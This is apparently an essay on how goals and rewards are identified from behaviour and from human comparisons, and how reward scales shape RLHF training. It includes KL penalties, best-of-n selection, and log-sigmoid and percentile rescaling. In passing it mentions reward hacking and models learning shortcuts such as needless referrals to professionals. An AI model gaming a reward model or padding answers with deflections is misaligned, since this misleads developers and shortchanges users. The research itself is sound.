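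Chalmers distinguishes two principles by which an internal state could get its content. Under an *information* principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions. Under a *use* principle, it represents whatever the processing and behaviour it drives are directed at. For example, a system desires something, roughly, if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. Information can't fix a goal's direction or scale, because z and −z³ carry exactly the same information about the water. Use can do more to fix them, although Chalmers notes that theories based on use often leave a lot undetermined. Researchers can get evidence of use by intervening on a state and watching what the system does, as in steering experiments.

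Evidence of this kind must single out one reading, but several may fit equally well. Researchers often test whether a network implements an algorithm by matching the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, then checking whether changing those states has the effects the algorithm predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found networks in which several different algorithms passed this test perfectly, and in which one algorithm matched several different parts of the same network.

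How much the test shows depends on which matchings are allowed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) tried flexible, non-linear matchings on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, and still got over 80% accuracy. It concludes that we learn nothing about a network from the method unless we limit the matching. This resembles the problem with the photographs, where z and z³ were interchangeable until we restricted f. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats passing the test as necessary for a valid interpretation and calls for further theory to supplement it.

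Even a complete wiring diagram can leave the direction open. Suppose the operator's control box contains a part that stores −z for each option, a part that picks the smallest value, and a crossed wire that makes the pump do the opposite of what was picked. The box drains tanks. It is a broken tank-filler if the crossed wire is a fault, but a working tank-drainer if the wire is part of the design. The diagram is the same in both cases, so the matter would have to be settled by the box's history, such as whether someone installed the wire on purpose. History is part of meaning in general on the *teleological* theories that Chalmers describes, which hold that a state's content depends on the environment in which the system evolved or learned.

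### Variable, variable with its user, or pattern of behaviour

These difficulties look different depending on whether one takes a goal to be the variable alone, the variable together with the mechanism that uses it, or a pattern in the agent's behaviour.

One argument for treating goals as separate from behaviour is that goals combine. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of wanting to run the Boston marathon and wanting to avoid injury, which together make a goal of running it uninjured. Combining two finished plans usually gives a different result from combining the goals and then planning. So an agent seems to need a reusable representation of the goal, which a description of its past behaviour doesn't provide.

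To move a goal from one agent to another, or add it to a second goal, we need to know how the original agent read the variable, because goals with different scales combine differently. Suppose the operator also wants to save electricity, and raising the water from 6 metres to 7 uses 2 units of it. If we subtract electricity from depth, the extra metre isn't worth pumping, because it adds 1 and the electricity subtracts 2. If we subtract electricity from the cube of the depth, z³, the same metre is worth pumping, because it adds 127.

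Interpretationists identify goals with patterns in behaviour. On their view, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. No particular internal state has to correspond to each desire. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) applies this view to language models. Chalmers takes a related but more cautious position in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He calls the models quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which lets him describe what a model's behaviour is aimed at without deciding whether it has a mind.

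An interpretationist can answer Armstrong and Mindermann. The hypothesis that the operator wants empty tanks and always fails predicts the operator's behaviour perfectly, so a good explanation must do more than predict. Davidson thought that interpreters must also interpret the agent as largely rational, a rule known as the principle of charity. If charity is part of what it is to have a goal, the reversed account is false, rather than a possibility we have failed to rule out. The drawback is that some questions about goals may have no answer. If Ada and Ben only ever faced gambles, both could count as fully rational under either description, and there might be no fact about which of them values each metre equally.

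Interpretationism also has trouble distinguishing goals that differ only in detail. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of an agent that wants to win a tennis match and one that wants to win it by a certain margin or within a certain time. Both may behave the same way. The paper argues that looking inside the agent doesn't avoid this problem, because one still has to decide what the internal states mean.

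Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for both internal representations and dispositions to act, which is close to treating the goal as the variable together with the mechanism that uses it. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that internal evidence can help much in identifying goals. They cite a list of features that desires typically have. An agent that desires something tends to act to bring it about, takes pleasure when it seems to have happened, and notices information that bears on it. They think that checking for such features requires watching a model across many situations, and that even perfect access to its internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

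Those extra features help when an operator's direction is unknown. Someone who wanted empty tanks and kept filling them by mistake would presumably be disappointed each time. Armstrong and Mindermann could reply that a sigh of disappointment is also behaviour, and that a strange enough planner could sigh at success. That is true, but the operator's actions, feelings and attention would then all have to be reversed together, and it is hard to say what wanting an empty tank would mean in that case.

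## Whether comparison data can reveal more than a ranking

Much of what language model developers know about people's wishes comes from comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the one that seems better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such picks to train a reward model, which gives every response a score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly on average. An average depends on the scale of the scores, but a single pick shows only which response the person preferred. The scale comes from an assumption about how often people pick the worse response.

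### Measuring differences by mistakes

The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. If r is the reward, a person picks response A over response B with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Solving for the rewards gives

r(A) − r(B) = log(P/(1 − P)).

The right-hand side is the log odds of picking A. If people pick A half the time, the two responses are equally good, and the more lopsided the picks, the larger the difference.

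Suppose the pump operator chooses repeatedly between water depths, picking 6 metres over an empty tank 73% of the time and 10 metres over 6 metres 88% of the time. The log odds are about 1 and 2, so the step from 6 to 10 is worth twice the step from 0 to 6. That ratio lies between the ratio for an operator who values depth and the ratio for one who values volume. We learn this without offering any lotteries. The zero is still arbitrary, and the unit depends on how inconsistently the operator chooses.

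Comparison data can contradict the Bradley–Terry assumption. Reward steps of 1 and 2 add up to 3, so the operator should pick 10 metres over an empty tank about 95% of the time. If the figure were 99%, no reward would fit. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that, in general, a Bradley–Terry reward exists exactly when the log odds around every closed loop of comparisons sum to zero.

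### When the form of the mistakes is unknown

People's mistakes may not follow this particular curve. Suppose we know only that the chance of picking A is some increasing function F of the difference in reward, the same function for every pair. Then we can use the frequencies to rank the differences but not to measure them. From 88% and 73% we can tell that the step from 6 to 10 is the larger one, but not how much larger. Suppes hoped to get the same kind of ranking of differences from his exchanges.

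A ranking of differences is sometimes enough to settle a choice between a lottery and a certain outcome. The original lottery, with a 55% chance of 10 metres and otherwise an empty tank, beats a certain 6 metres if the upper step is worth more than 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, of the lower one. This operator's upper step is worth more than the lower one, so the lottery wins whatever F is. This assumes that the values behind the operator's picks also govern the operator's gambles, which would be true of Ben but not of Ada. If the two frequencies were reversed, we would know only that the ratio was below 1, which wouldn't settle the choice.

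The ranking of outcomes depends even less on assumptions about the noise. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) considers noise from a broad family of single-peaked distributions. Any utility gap above a chosen size moves the choice frequency at least a known distance from 50%, so an algorithm can recover the order without knowing which distribution produced the noise.

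With enough different outcomes the scale comes back too. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, leaves F completely unknown and considers prompts with three or more responses. Suppose someone replaces every difference d by m(d), where m is increasing, and alters F to compensate. The difference between the first response and the third is the sum of the two differences in between, and this has to be true after the replacement as well. So

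m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

If the responses in the data cover enough values of u and v, the only increasing functions with this property are multiplications by a positive constant. The data then determine the reward up to a common unit and a separate zero for each prompt. Three depths are too few for this argument, but a tank whose water can stand at any depth provides all the triples the argument requires.

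A simulation in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) suggests that the exact shape of the noise curve matters little. The simulated person's mistakes followed a logistic curve, but learners that assumed only a mixture of three bell curves still kept their gains in recovering the person's preference weights. Pairwise choices can't reveal some other features of the noise. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves, for normally distributed utilities, that they can't reveal whether a person's valuations of two responses tend to rise and fall together. The paper proposes asking people to pick the best of three responses.

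All this depends on F being the same for every pair, and that is the weakest point. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from comparisons that are hard because the difference is hidden. A fluent answer with a subtle factual error may split people evenly against a correct one, even though the correct one is far better. In Xing's model the log odds for a pair are

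η + βΔ,

where Δ is the difference a person would see after careful thought, β is the attention the pair receives, and η is a default, such as a liking for whichever response comes first. If β can vary from pair to pair, then any reward with the right order fits the data even when η is zero, because one can set each β to the observed log odds divided by the assumed difference. The cardinal content is gone. If η can vary freely as well, so is the ranking.

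Developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model anyway can get the order wrong. In Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C. People prefer A to B and A to C by log odds of ε each, and B to C by 5ε, because the difference between B and C is easy to see. When the log odds are small and each pair comes up equally often, an option's fitted score is proportional to the sum of its log odds against the others, apart from a constant. The sum is 2ε for A and 5ε − ε = 4ε for B, so the reward model ranks B first, although most people choose A over either alternative. Xing also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models, and found more cyclic structure than sampling noise would produce.

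One remedy is to supplement comparisons with data on how often a response's utility exceeds each of two fixed levels, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does. It models each response's utility as normally distributed, with a spread that can differ between responses. The two frequencies then give two equations for two unknowns, the mean and spread of that response's utility.

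### A safe action and a risky one

Researchers in reinforcement learning often ask people to compare stretches of behaviour, called trajectory fragments or segments. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of what such comparisons can fail to reveal. An agent chooses once between a safe action, which gives a reward of 0, and a risky action, which gives a reward of either r or −10 with equal chance. Someone who compares the three outcomes without error ranks r above 0 and 0 above −10 for any positive r.

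If r is 11, the risky action yields 0.5 on average and is the better choice. If r is 9, it yields −0.5 on average and the safe action is better. The comparisons are identical in the two cases, so the agent could not determine which action is better even from infinitely many of them.

A less reliable judge would be more useful here. Suppose the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model with all rewards multiplied by 0.1, which makes mistakes common. This judge picks 0 over −10 about 73% of the time, and picks r over 0 about 75% of the time if r is 11 and 71% if r is 9. The agent should take the risk if the judge picks r over 0 more often than it picks 0 over −10, and this would hold for any increasing F. A sharper judge, whose rewards are not scaled down, picks 0 over r only about once in 60,000 comparisons if r is 11 and once in 8,100 if r is 9. One could still tell the two cases apart, but only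 with a great many comparisons. As the judge approaches perfection, this information disappears, because only the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart the rewards are.

### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which changes to a reward function each kind of data fails to rule out. The analysis assumes that the data are unlimited and that people behave as the learning method supposes.

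How precisely noiseless comparisons of fragments determine the rewards depends on the environment. At best, they determine the rewards up to multiplication by a positive number, which never changes a comparison. At worst, they determine them only up to a *zero-preserving monotone transformation*, which keeps the order of single-step rewards and leaves zero fixed. Zero must stay fixed because a judge can compare a step with an empty fragment, whose return is 0, and so reveal whether the step's reward is positive, negative or zero.

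Comparisons constrain the rewards least in Knox and colleagues' example. Only one step there has a nonzero reward, so any values with the same signs could replace r and −10. The constraint is tightest in an environment that Skalse and colleagues describe, which has a single state and two actions. The actions give rewards of 1 and 1 + γ, where γ is the discount factor applied to the next step's reward. Taking the first action twice gives a total of 1 + γ, the same as taking the second once. A faultless judge reports the tie, and only multiplying the rewards by a positive number preserves it. Ordinal judgments carry cardinal information here because the judge compares sums of rewards, as with the two-day plans for the tank.

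If the judge's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry curve with a known reliability β, comparisons of fragments determine the reward exactly. The reward of any step is the log odds of preferring it to the empty fragment, divided by β. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on the precise form of the noise.

Comparisons of whole courses of action leave a little more freedom in the reward. *Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole course, these additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. If Φ is the same at every possible starting state, all returns shift by the same constant and no comparison changes.

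| Data | Changes to the reward that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | None |
| Exact returns of whole courses | Shaping with Φ equal to zero at every start |
| Noisy comparisons of whole courses | Shaping with Φ equal at every start |
| Comparisons of lotteries over whole courses | The same shaping, and positive scaling |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole courses | At least the same shaping and positive scaling; the full class is unknown |
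| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Between positive scaling and all zero-preserving monotone transformations |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Any shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible results without changing its average |
| Optimal behaviour, showing every best action | Any change that keeps the same best actions |

The table leaves out rewards for steps that can't happen. The row on lotteries is the von Neumann–Morgenstern result applied to returns. Skalse and colleagues translate this result into changes to the reward of each step.

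A gap in the data matters only if it affects the intended use. Most of these sources are good enough for finding the best behaviour in the environment the data came from. Noiseless comparisons of fragments are the notable exception, for the reason in Knox and colleagues' example. Moving to a new environment is harder because behaviour depends only on an action's average reward over its possible results. If the probabilities of those results change, a reward learned from behaviour may be almost arbitrary. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the framework to observers who are wrong about how the agent chooses.

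The catalogue also assumes that people judge a fragment by the reward inside it. Knox and colleagues doubt this and propose that people judge a fragment by its *regret*, which measures how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. Such a judge prefers the risky action if r is 11, even when it ends in −10, and the safe action if r is 9, even over a risky action that happened to win. Noiseless comparisons then determine the best behaviour. In a simple delivery game, regret predicted people's choices better than the sum of rewards did. But the judge must already know which actions are best, which is a demanding assumption when people want a machine's help because they don't know. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) makes a related assumption, that people count the value of the state in which a fragment ends as well as the rewards within it. Preferences between fragments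 then determine the reward up to a positive affine transformation.

Even noisy comparisons can fail to show whether an agent should seek or avoid a goal if the two segments in each pair have the same length, because adding a constant to the reward for each step then raises both totals equally. Knox and colleagues describe a task in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so it hurries there. Adding 2 to the reward for every step means the agent gains 1 point per step, so it avoids the goal for as long as it can. Skalse and colleagues' stronger result does not have this problem because it allows segments of different lengths. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) added 50 artificial comparisons designed to counter such shifts, and the learned rewards then produced near-optimal behaviour more often.

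### Asking people what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's proof that comparisons of responses can't always identify the best model uses only two prompts. Suppose the only available models are A, which answers the first prompt better, and B, which answers the second better. One developer prefers A because they care more about the first prompt, while another cares more about the second and prefers B. Both agree on which response to each prompt is better, so they supply identical data. Any training procedure must therefore choose the same model for both developers, and one of them won't get the model they prefer.

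Whitfill and Slocum argue that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't get round this, because how often people pick one response over another doesn't measure how much the choice matters. Almost everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling error, and almost everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, though the stakes are very different. Preference datasets also usually contain each pair only once, so a reward model has to estimate the frequency for that pair by generalising from others.

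To measure how strongly labelers preferred one response to another, Whitfill and Slocum asked five of them to state the most they would pay to get the better of two responses instead of the worse one. The resulting dataset contains over 25,000 such judgments. One was 6.34 for a proper list of data structures instead of an error code, and another was 0.13 for a slightly more formal explanation of "nuclear family". The labelers reported that stating an amount took 6–10% longer than simply picking the better response. Whitfill and Slocum then adapted direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, to fit the stated amounts instead of the picks. They prove that with complete and accurate amounts, maximising the average reward always selects the best model.

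In the first of three experiments, labelers judged responses to three prompts and then said which of two models, differing only on those prompts, they preferred overall. Over 401 trials, the cardinal method favoured the preferred model 90.27% of the time and ordinary DPO 83.29%. The methods disagreed in only 48 trials, where the cardinal method succeeded 91.67% of the time and DPO 33.33%. (If the labeler was indifferent, both methods were counted as successful.) This experiment is the most convincing of the three because neither method used the labelers' overall choice as an input. It also shows that a ranking was usually enough to identify the preferred model.

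The second experiment used an existing reward model as a stand-in for human values. Ordinary DPO was trained on which response scored higher, while the cardinal method also used the size of the difference. The cardinal method ended with a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. This measures the benefit of perfect cardinal labels, which people can't be expected to give.

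The third used the human judgments to train a language model with 7 billion parameters.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal method |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response, all cases equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as rated by another language model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Cases where the improvement was one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
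| Cases where the improvement was one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard, against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The two methods get about the same number of cases right, but they differ in which ones. Ordinary DPO did clearly better on style, as one would expect if it gives small improvements as much weight as large ones. The row weighted by willingness to pay favours the cardinal method partly because that method trained on the same kind of label. The cardinal method's advantage also depends on how closely the trained model must stay to the original. At one setting it found the preferred response in 65% of cases, against 50% for ordinary DPO, and at another both scored 34%.

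The labels may be unreliable. Nobody paid anything, and people may state higher amounts when the money is imaginary, although Whitfill and Slocum cite a review that found no major difference between stated and real payments. If labelers overstate every amount by the same factor, the choice of model doesn't change, but if they exaggerate small improvements more than large ones, the scale is distorted. The method also assumes that utility is linear in money, so that an improvement worth $5 is five times as good as one worth $1. If each further dollar is harder to give up, the stated amounts understate the large improvements, though probably not by much for small sums. Whitfill and Slocum adjust for differences between labelers by dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation, which assumes that everyone cares equally strongly overall. On a small set of shared examples, the labelers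 agreed only about 67% of the time.

### Ordinal questions that would work

The theorem covers only comparisons between responses to a single prompt. Other ordinal questions can reveal more without numerical labels. For example, the two developers would give different answers if asked which model they preferred. Whitfill and Slocum show that a full ranking of models, including random mixtures of them, determines the reward up to a common positive factor and a separate constant for each prompt. The proof uses the same averaging argument that fixes an expected utility scale.

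The constants don't affect the choice of model, because every model has to answer every prompt. They do affect comparisons between the score of a poem and the score of a piece of code. *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on the strength of preferences, notes that such a comparison has no basis if people only compared poems with poems and code with code.

A person might need weeks to choose between two whole models. Choosing between lotteries would take less time. One could ask a developer whether they would rather fix the first prompt for certain or have an even chance of fixing the second, and Whitfill and Slocum list such choices among their ideas for future work. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) adds preferences between whole policies to the kinds of feedback that a theory of reward learning should cover.

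A few cardinal judgments may also be enough. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider a model that has m strategies for answering queries but can't tell every query apart, so it must use one strategy for many of them. Even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons from a single labeler, any training method can produce a model worse than the best available by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m. With a number of cardinal judgments proportional to (log m)², training can produce a model within a constant factor of the best available. These judgments could be as simple as flagging especially bad responses.

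Zhao and colleagues also show that noise doesn't always help. Suppose the labeler follows another form of the Bradley–Terry model, picking the first response over the second with probability u₁/(u₁ + u₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the responses' utilities. Doubling the utility of every response to one query leaves all the frequencies unchanged, so we still can't tell from them which queries matter most. The loss can then grow as fast as m.

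The strategies most at risk are those that are rarely anyone's first choice but seldom fail. Zhao and colleagues suggest backtracking as an example, where a model stops to check and correct its reasoning. For 50 questions, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct answer that didn't, and asked another language model, standing in for a human labeler, to choose. It usually chose the answer without backtracking. That is sensible when both answers are right, but a model trained on such choices may stop backtracking on harder questions, where it would have corrected mistakes.

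### When some people care more than others

When a model must satisfy many users rather than one person or developer, a comparison can also hide how much each user cares. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility a model could achieve to the average utility the training method achieves. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user follows a Bradley–Terry model, in which β measures how reliably users pick what they prefer.

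Suppose β is 5 and there are many possible responses, one of them special. About 20% of users give the special response a utility of 1 and all others 0. The remaining 80% give it 0 and each of the others 0.1. When the special response is compared with another, users in the minority pick it 99% of the time and users in the majority pick it 38% of the time. Across the population the split is 50–50, the same as between any two ordinary responses. If each user supplies only one comparison, the data don't reveal which response is special, even though its average utility is 0.20, about 2.5 times the 0.08 of every other response.

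The trouble lies in the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve. The minority's stake is ten times the majority's, but it moves a user's pick only about four times as far from 50% (49 points against 12), because a probability can't go above 100%. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

when there are many responses and each user makes one comparison. For β = 5 this is about 2.53. For large β it is roughly β/2, so here too, more reliable users can make matters worse.

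RLHF does not reach this limit. Its distortion can be about β, and it can grow exponentially with β when developers require the trained model to stay close to the original, as they usually do. For some ways of choosing which pairs users see, the distortion has no bound. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons on average. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the formula above, with or without the requirement to stay close to the original model.

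Many repeated comparisons from the same user would reveal that user's differences in utility, just as they did for the pump operator. Adding those differences across users requires the further assumption that equally reliable picks reflect equally strong preferences in different people. Under that assumption, a user who cares a great deal but reads carelessly would count for less than one who cares little but reads carefully.

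## Whether the choice of scale changes what an optimizer does

When a reward model ranks responses correctly but its scale is arbitrary, the choice of scale can still matter, depending on how a developer uses the scores. A program that keeps the highest-scoring response will choose the same one on any scale that preserves the ranking. But changing the scale generally changes the result of a training method that weighs the score against something else, such as staying close to the original model.

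### Keeping the best of several responses

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose a controller proposes water depths for a tank of 0, 6 or 10 metres at random, each with probability 1/3. If we take two proposals and keep the deeper one, we get 10 metres with probability 5/9, 6 metres with probability 3/9 and 0 metres with probability 1/9. These probabilities stay the same if we compare volumes instead of depths, because volume increases with depth.

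Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* that best-of-n selection gives at least as high a reward as the original model at every quantile. This is the same dominance relation described earlier for lotteries, so best-of-n selection does not lower the average reward, whichever increasing scale is used to measure it.

The scale also has no effect on how far best-of-n moves away from the original model. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

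KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives response y, and π(y) is the new probability. It is zero if nothing has changed. Under mild conditions, Mroueh shows that for best-of-n it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 for two responses and 0.64 for four.

### Training with a KL penalty

Developers more often train the model itself. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, partly to limit *reward hacking*, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model. The training then maximises

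E[u(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where u is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't help, so u(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every response. Solving for π gives

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(u(y)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Adding a constant to u changes only Z. Multiplying u by 2 has the same effect as halving β, because the optimum depends on the reward and β only through their ratio (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026, *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*). The unit, which is arbitrary in expected utility theory, therefore matters here unless we adjust β to match. A nonlinear increasing change of scale usually changes the optimum in a way that no adjustment of β can undo.

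To see the effect, rescale depth and volume so that both run from 0 to 1, and set β = 1.

| Procedure | Empty | 6 metres | 10 metres | Expected depth | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 5.33 | 0 |
| KL penalty, reward z | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 6.88 | 0.07 |
| KL penalty, reward z³ | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 6.98 | 0.10 |
| Best of two, any increasing scale | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 7.56 | 0.16 |

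Rewarding volume gives a slightly higher expected depth than rewarding depth, but only because it moves the controller further from the original. If we reward depth and lower β to about 0.85, the controller moves just as far and the expected depth is 7.11. For any given KL divergence, rewarding depth with a suitable β gives the highest possible expected depth. So someone who cares about depth, and about staying close to the original controller, needs to know the scale. As β approaches zero, every increasing scale leads to a full tank.

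Changing the form of the penalty can have the same effect as changing the scale of the reward. Some methods swap π and π₀ in the divergence. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that this gives the same optimum as keeping the usual penalty and applying a strictly increasing, strictly convex function to the reward. For the tank, the swap changes the probabilities for reward z to 0.20, 0.31 and 0.49.

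### What a correct ranking guarantees

Training with a KL penalty can improve a model even when the reward is correct only in how it orders responses. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call a reward *rank-preserving* if it scores one response above another whenever the first is truly better. They prove that the optimal model under any such reward has a higher expected true reward than the original model.

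We can see why by writing w(y) for π(y)/π₀(y), the factor by which training multiplies the probability of a response. These factors average 1 under the original model, so the gain in true reward r is

E_π[r] − E_π₀[r] = Cov_π₀(w, r),

the covariance of w and r under the original model. Better responses have larger factors, so the covariance is positive. This uses only the order of r, so the improvement holds on every increasing scale of the true reward as well.

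The theorem requires that the original model give every response some probability and that at least two responses differ in true reward. It also applies to the exact optimum, which real training may not reach. To get a rank-preserving reward from comparisons, Nishimori and colleagues assume that the data are unlimited and every pair can appear, that people choose the better response more often than not, and that recording errors flip answers at fixed rates below one half. They acknowledge that real errors are more likely when two responses are similar.

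Their method gives up the distances between responses to rank them more reliably. It trains with a *symmetric loss*, for which the penalties for ordering a pair correctly and for ordering it wrongly add up to a constant. Randomly flipping labels then shrinks all differences in expected loss by the same factor, so the same reward still fits best. With 40% of the labels in one dataset flipped, a model trained with a symmetric loss won 60.7% of comparisons against reference responses, compared with 55.5% for ordinary DPO.

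The theorem guarantees that every rank-preserving reward leads to some improvement, but it doesn't specify how much, so it gives no reason to prefer one such reward over another. If the reward is 0 for an empty tank, 0.001 for 6 metres and 0.002 for 10, the ranking is perfect, but at β = 1 the expected depth rises by only about 3 millimetres. The scale can also affect how fast a model learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a common kind of training is slow when the original model's responses all get similar scores. A reward model with a more accurate ranking can therefore lead to slower learning than one with a less accurate ranking.

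### Choosing a scale on purpose

If every increasing scale keeps the ranking, a developer might ask which one trains the best model. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) asked this in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They answered by treating quality as a yes-or-no matter. A response is either good or not, and the trained model should respond as the original model would if it gave only good responses. By Bayes' rule, each response then has a probability proportional to

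π₀(y) × P(good | y).

Training with β = 1 makes the probability proportional to π₀(y) exp(u(y)), so the right reward is u(y) = log P(good | y). Wang and colleagues count a response as good if someone would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives

u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r_ref), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

Here r is the raw reward and r_ref is the reference response's reward. The rescaled reward rises almost linearly with r when r is well below r_ref, and is nearly flat when r is well above it.

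Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. Training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of producing the second rather than the first by about 10, although a person would hardly notice the difference between the two responses. Training on the log-sigmoid reward multiplies those odds by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

The reference has to depend on the prompt, because comparisons leave an arbitrary constant in the raw reward for each prompt. This constant affects the optimizer only when the reward is transformed nonlinearly. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set r_ref near the 85th percentile of the original model's scores. For harmlessness, they used canned refusals. Subtracting the reference alone made no difference, and transforming the reward without subtracting the reference made results worse.

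The log-sigmoid scale also changes what it means to add two rewards. If judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response, the sum of the two logarithms is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good in both ways. Suppose response A beats the reference 90% of the time on each property, while B beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards have the same sum, so training on the raw rewards favours neither response. But A has a 0.81 probability of being good in both ways and B has 0.45, so training on the log-sigmoid scale favours A by a factor of about 1.8.

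When rewards are added together, the choice of scale can affect even best-of-n selection, because rescaling each reward first can change which response has the highest total. Wang and colleagues found that adding rescaled rewards worked better in both best-of-n selection and training.

In the training experiments with a single reward, models trained on the log-sigmoid scale did better than those trained on the raw scale at every KL divergence tested, whether the judge was a larger reward model or a prompted language model. They also relied less on shortcuts such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional. The log-sigmoid scale may help partly because it matches what people want, since improving an excellent response may matter little to them. It may also help by ignoring high scores, which the reward model gets wrong most often. The experiments don't separate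 these explanations, so they don't show that the log-sigmoid scale is the scale of anyone's goal.

### Scales that depend on how people use the model

If developers plan to give users the best of four responses, a mediocre response will rarely be selected, so training should concentrate on the top of the ranking. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) derive a reward scale from the selection procedure. They aim to maximize the win rate of the trained model's selected responses against the original model's selected responses, minus a KL penalty. They prove that ordinary training with a suitably transformed reward achieves this. At the optimum, the transformed reward of a response equals the rate at which the win rate rises as that response becomes more probable.

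The method first replaces each score with the share of the original model's responses that it beats, counting ties as half. In the tank example, this gives 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, and training with β = 1 gives probabilities of 0.23, 0.32 and 0.45. These numbers are the same whether we recovered depth or volume, because strictly increasing transformations don't change percentiles. Best-of-n selection also depends only on rank, so in the idealised case where no two responses tie, the best transformation to apply next depends on n and β but not on the original scale.

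For best-of-four, the transformation e^(10u), where u is the percentile, came close to the best one. It is nearly flat at the bottom and steep at the top. Against an attacker who samples four responses and uses the worst, a function that is steep at the bottom, −e^(−10u), did well. In training experiments with Google's PaLM 2 models, win rates after selection were higher than the best existing method's by up to 3% for helpfulness, up to 8% for summaries, and up to 5% against the simulated attacker.

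Percentiles give an ordinalist a numerical scale without any cardinal data, but the distances on it depend on how often the original model gives each response, not on how strongly anyone prefers one response to another. Because the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1 for every prompt, a prompt where all the responses are about equally good counts as much as one where some are dangerous. Whitfill and Slocum raised the same problem about comparison data.

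Matrenok and colleagues derive a similar transformation for models that get k attempts at a problem and need only one success. The reward for a correct answer should be multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the trained model's success rate on the problem. With four attempts, the multiplier is about 2.9 for a problem the trained model solves 10% of the time and 0.004 for one it solves 90% of the time. A developer can calculate p before training from the original model's success rate. In tests on mathematics and programming, the resulting method matched one that needed several responses for every training step, while using a fraction of the computation.

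### What developers have learned about choosing a scale

When an answer is either right or wrong, a monotone change of scale makes no difference within a single question, because there are only two levels. It matters when a model is trained on many questions at once. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular training algorithms raise the average of h(p), where p is the chance of answering a question correctly and h is an increasing function. For REINFORCE, the oldest of these algorithms, h(p) is p itself. For a method that trains only on sampled correct answers, it is approximately log p. For GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation on each question, it is approximately the arcsine of √p.

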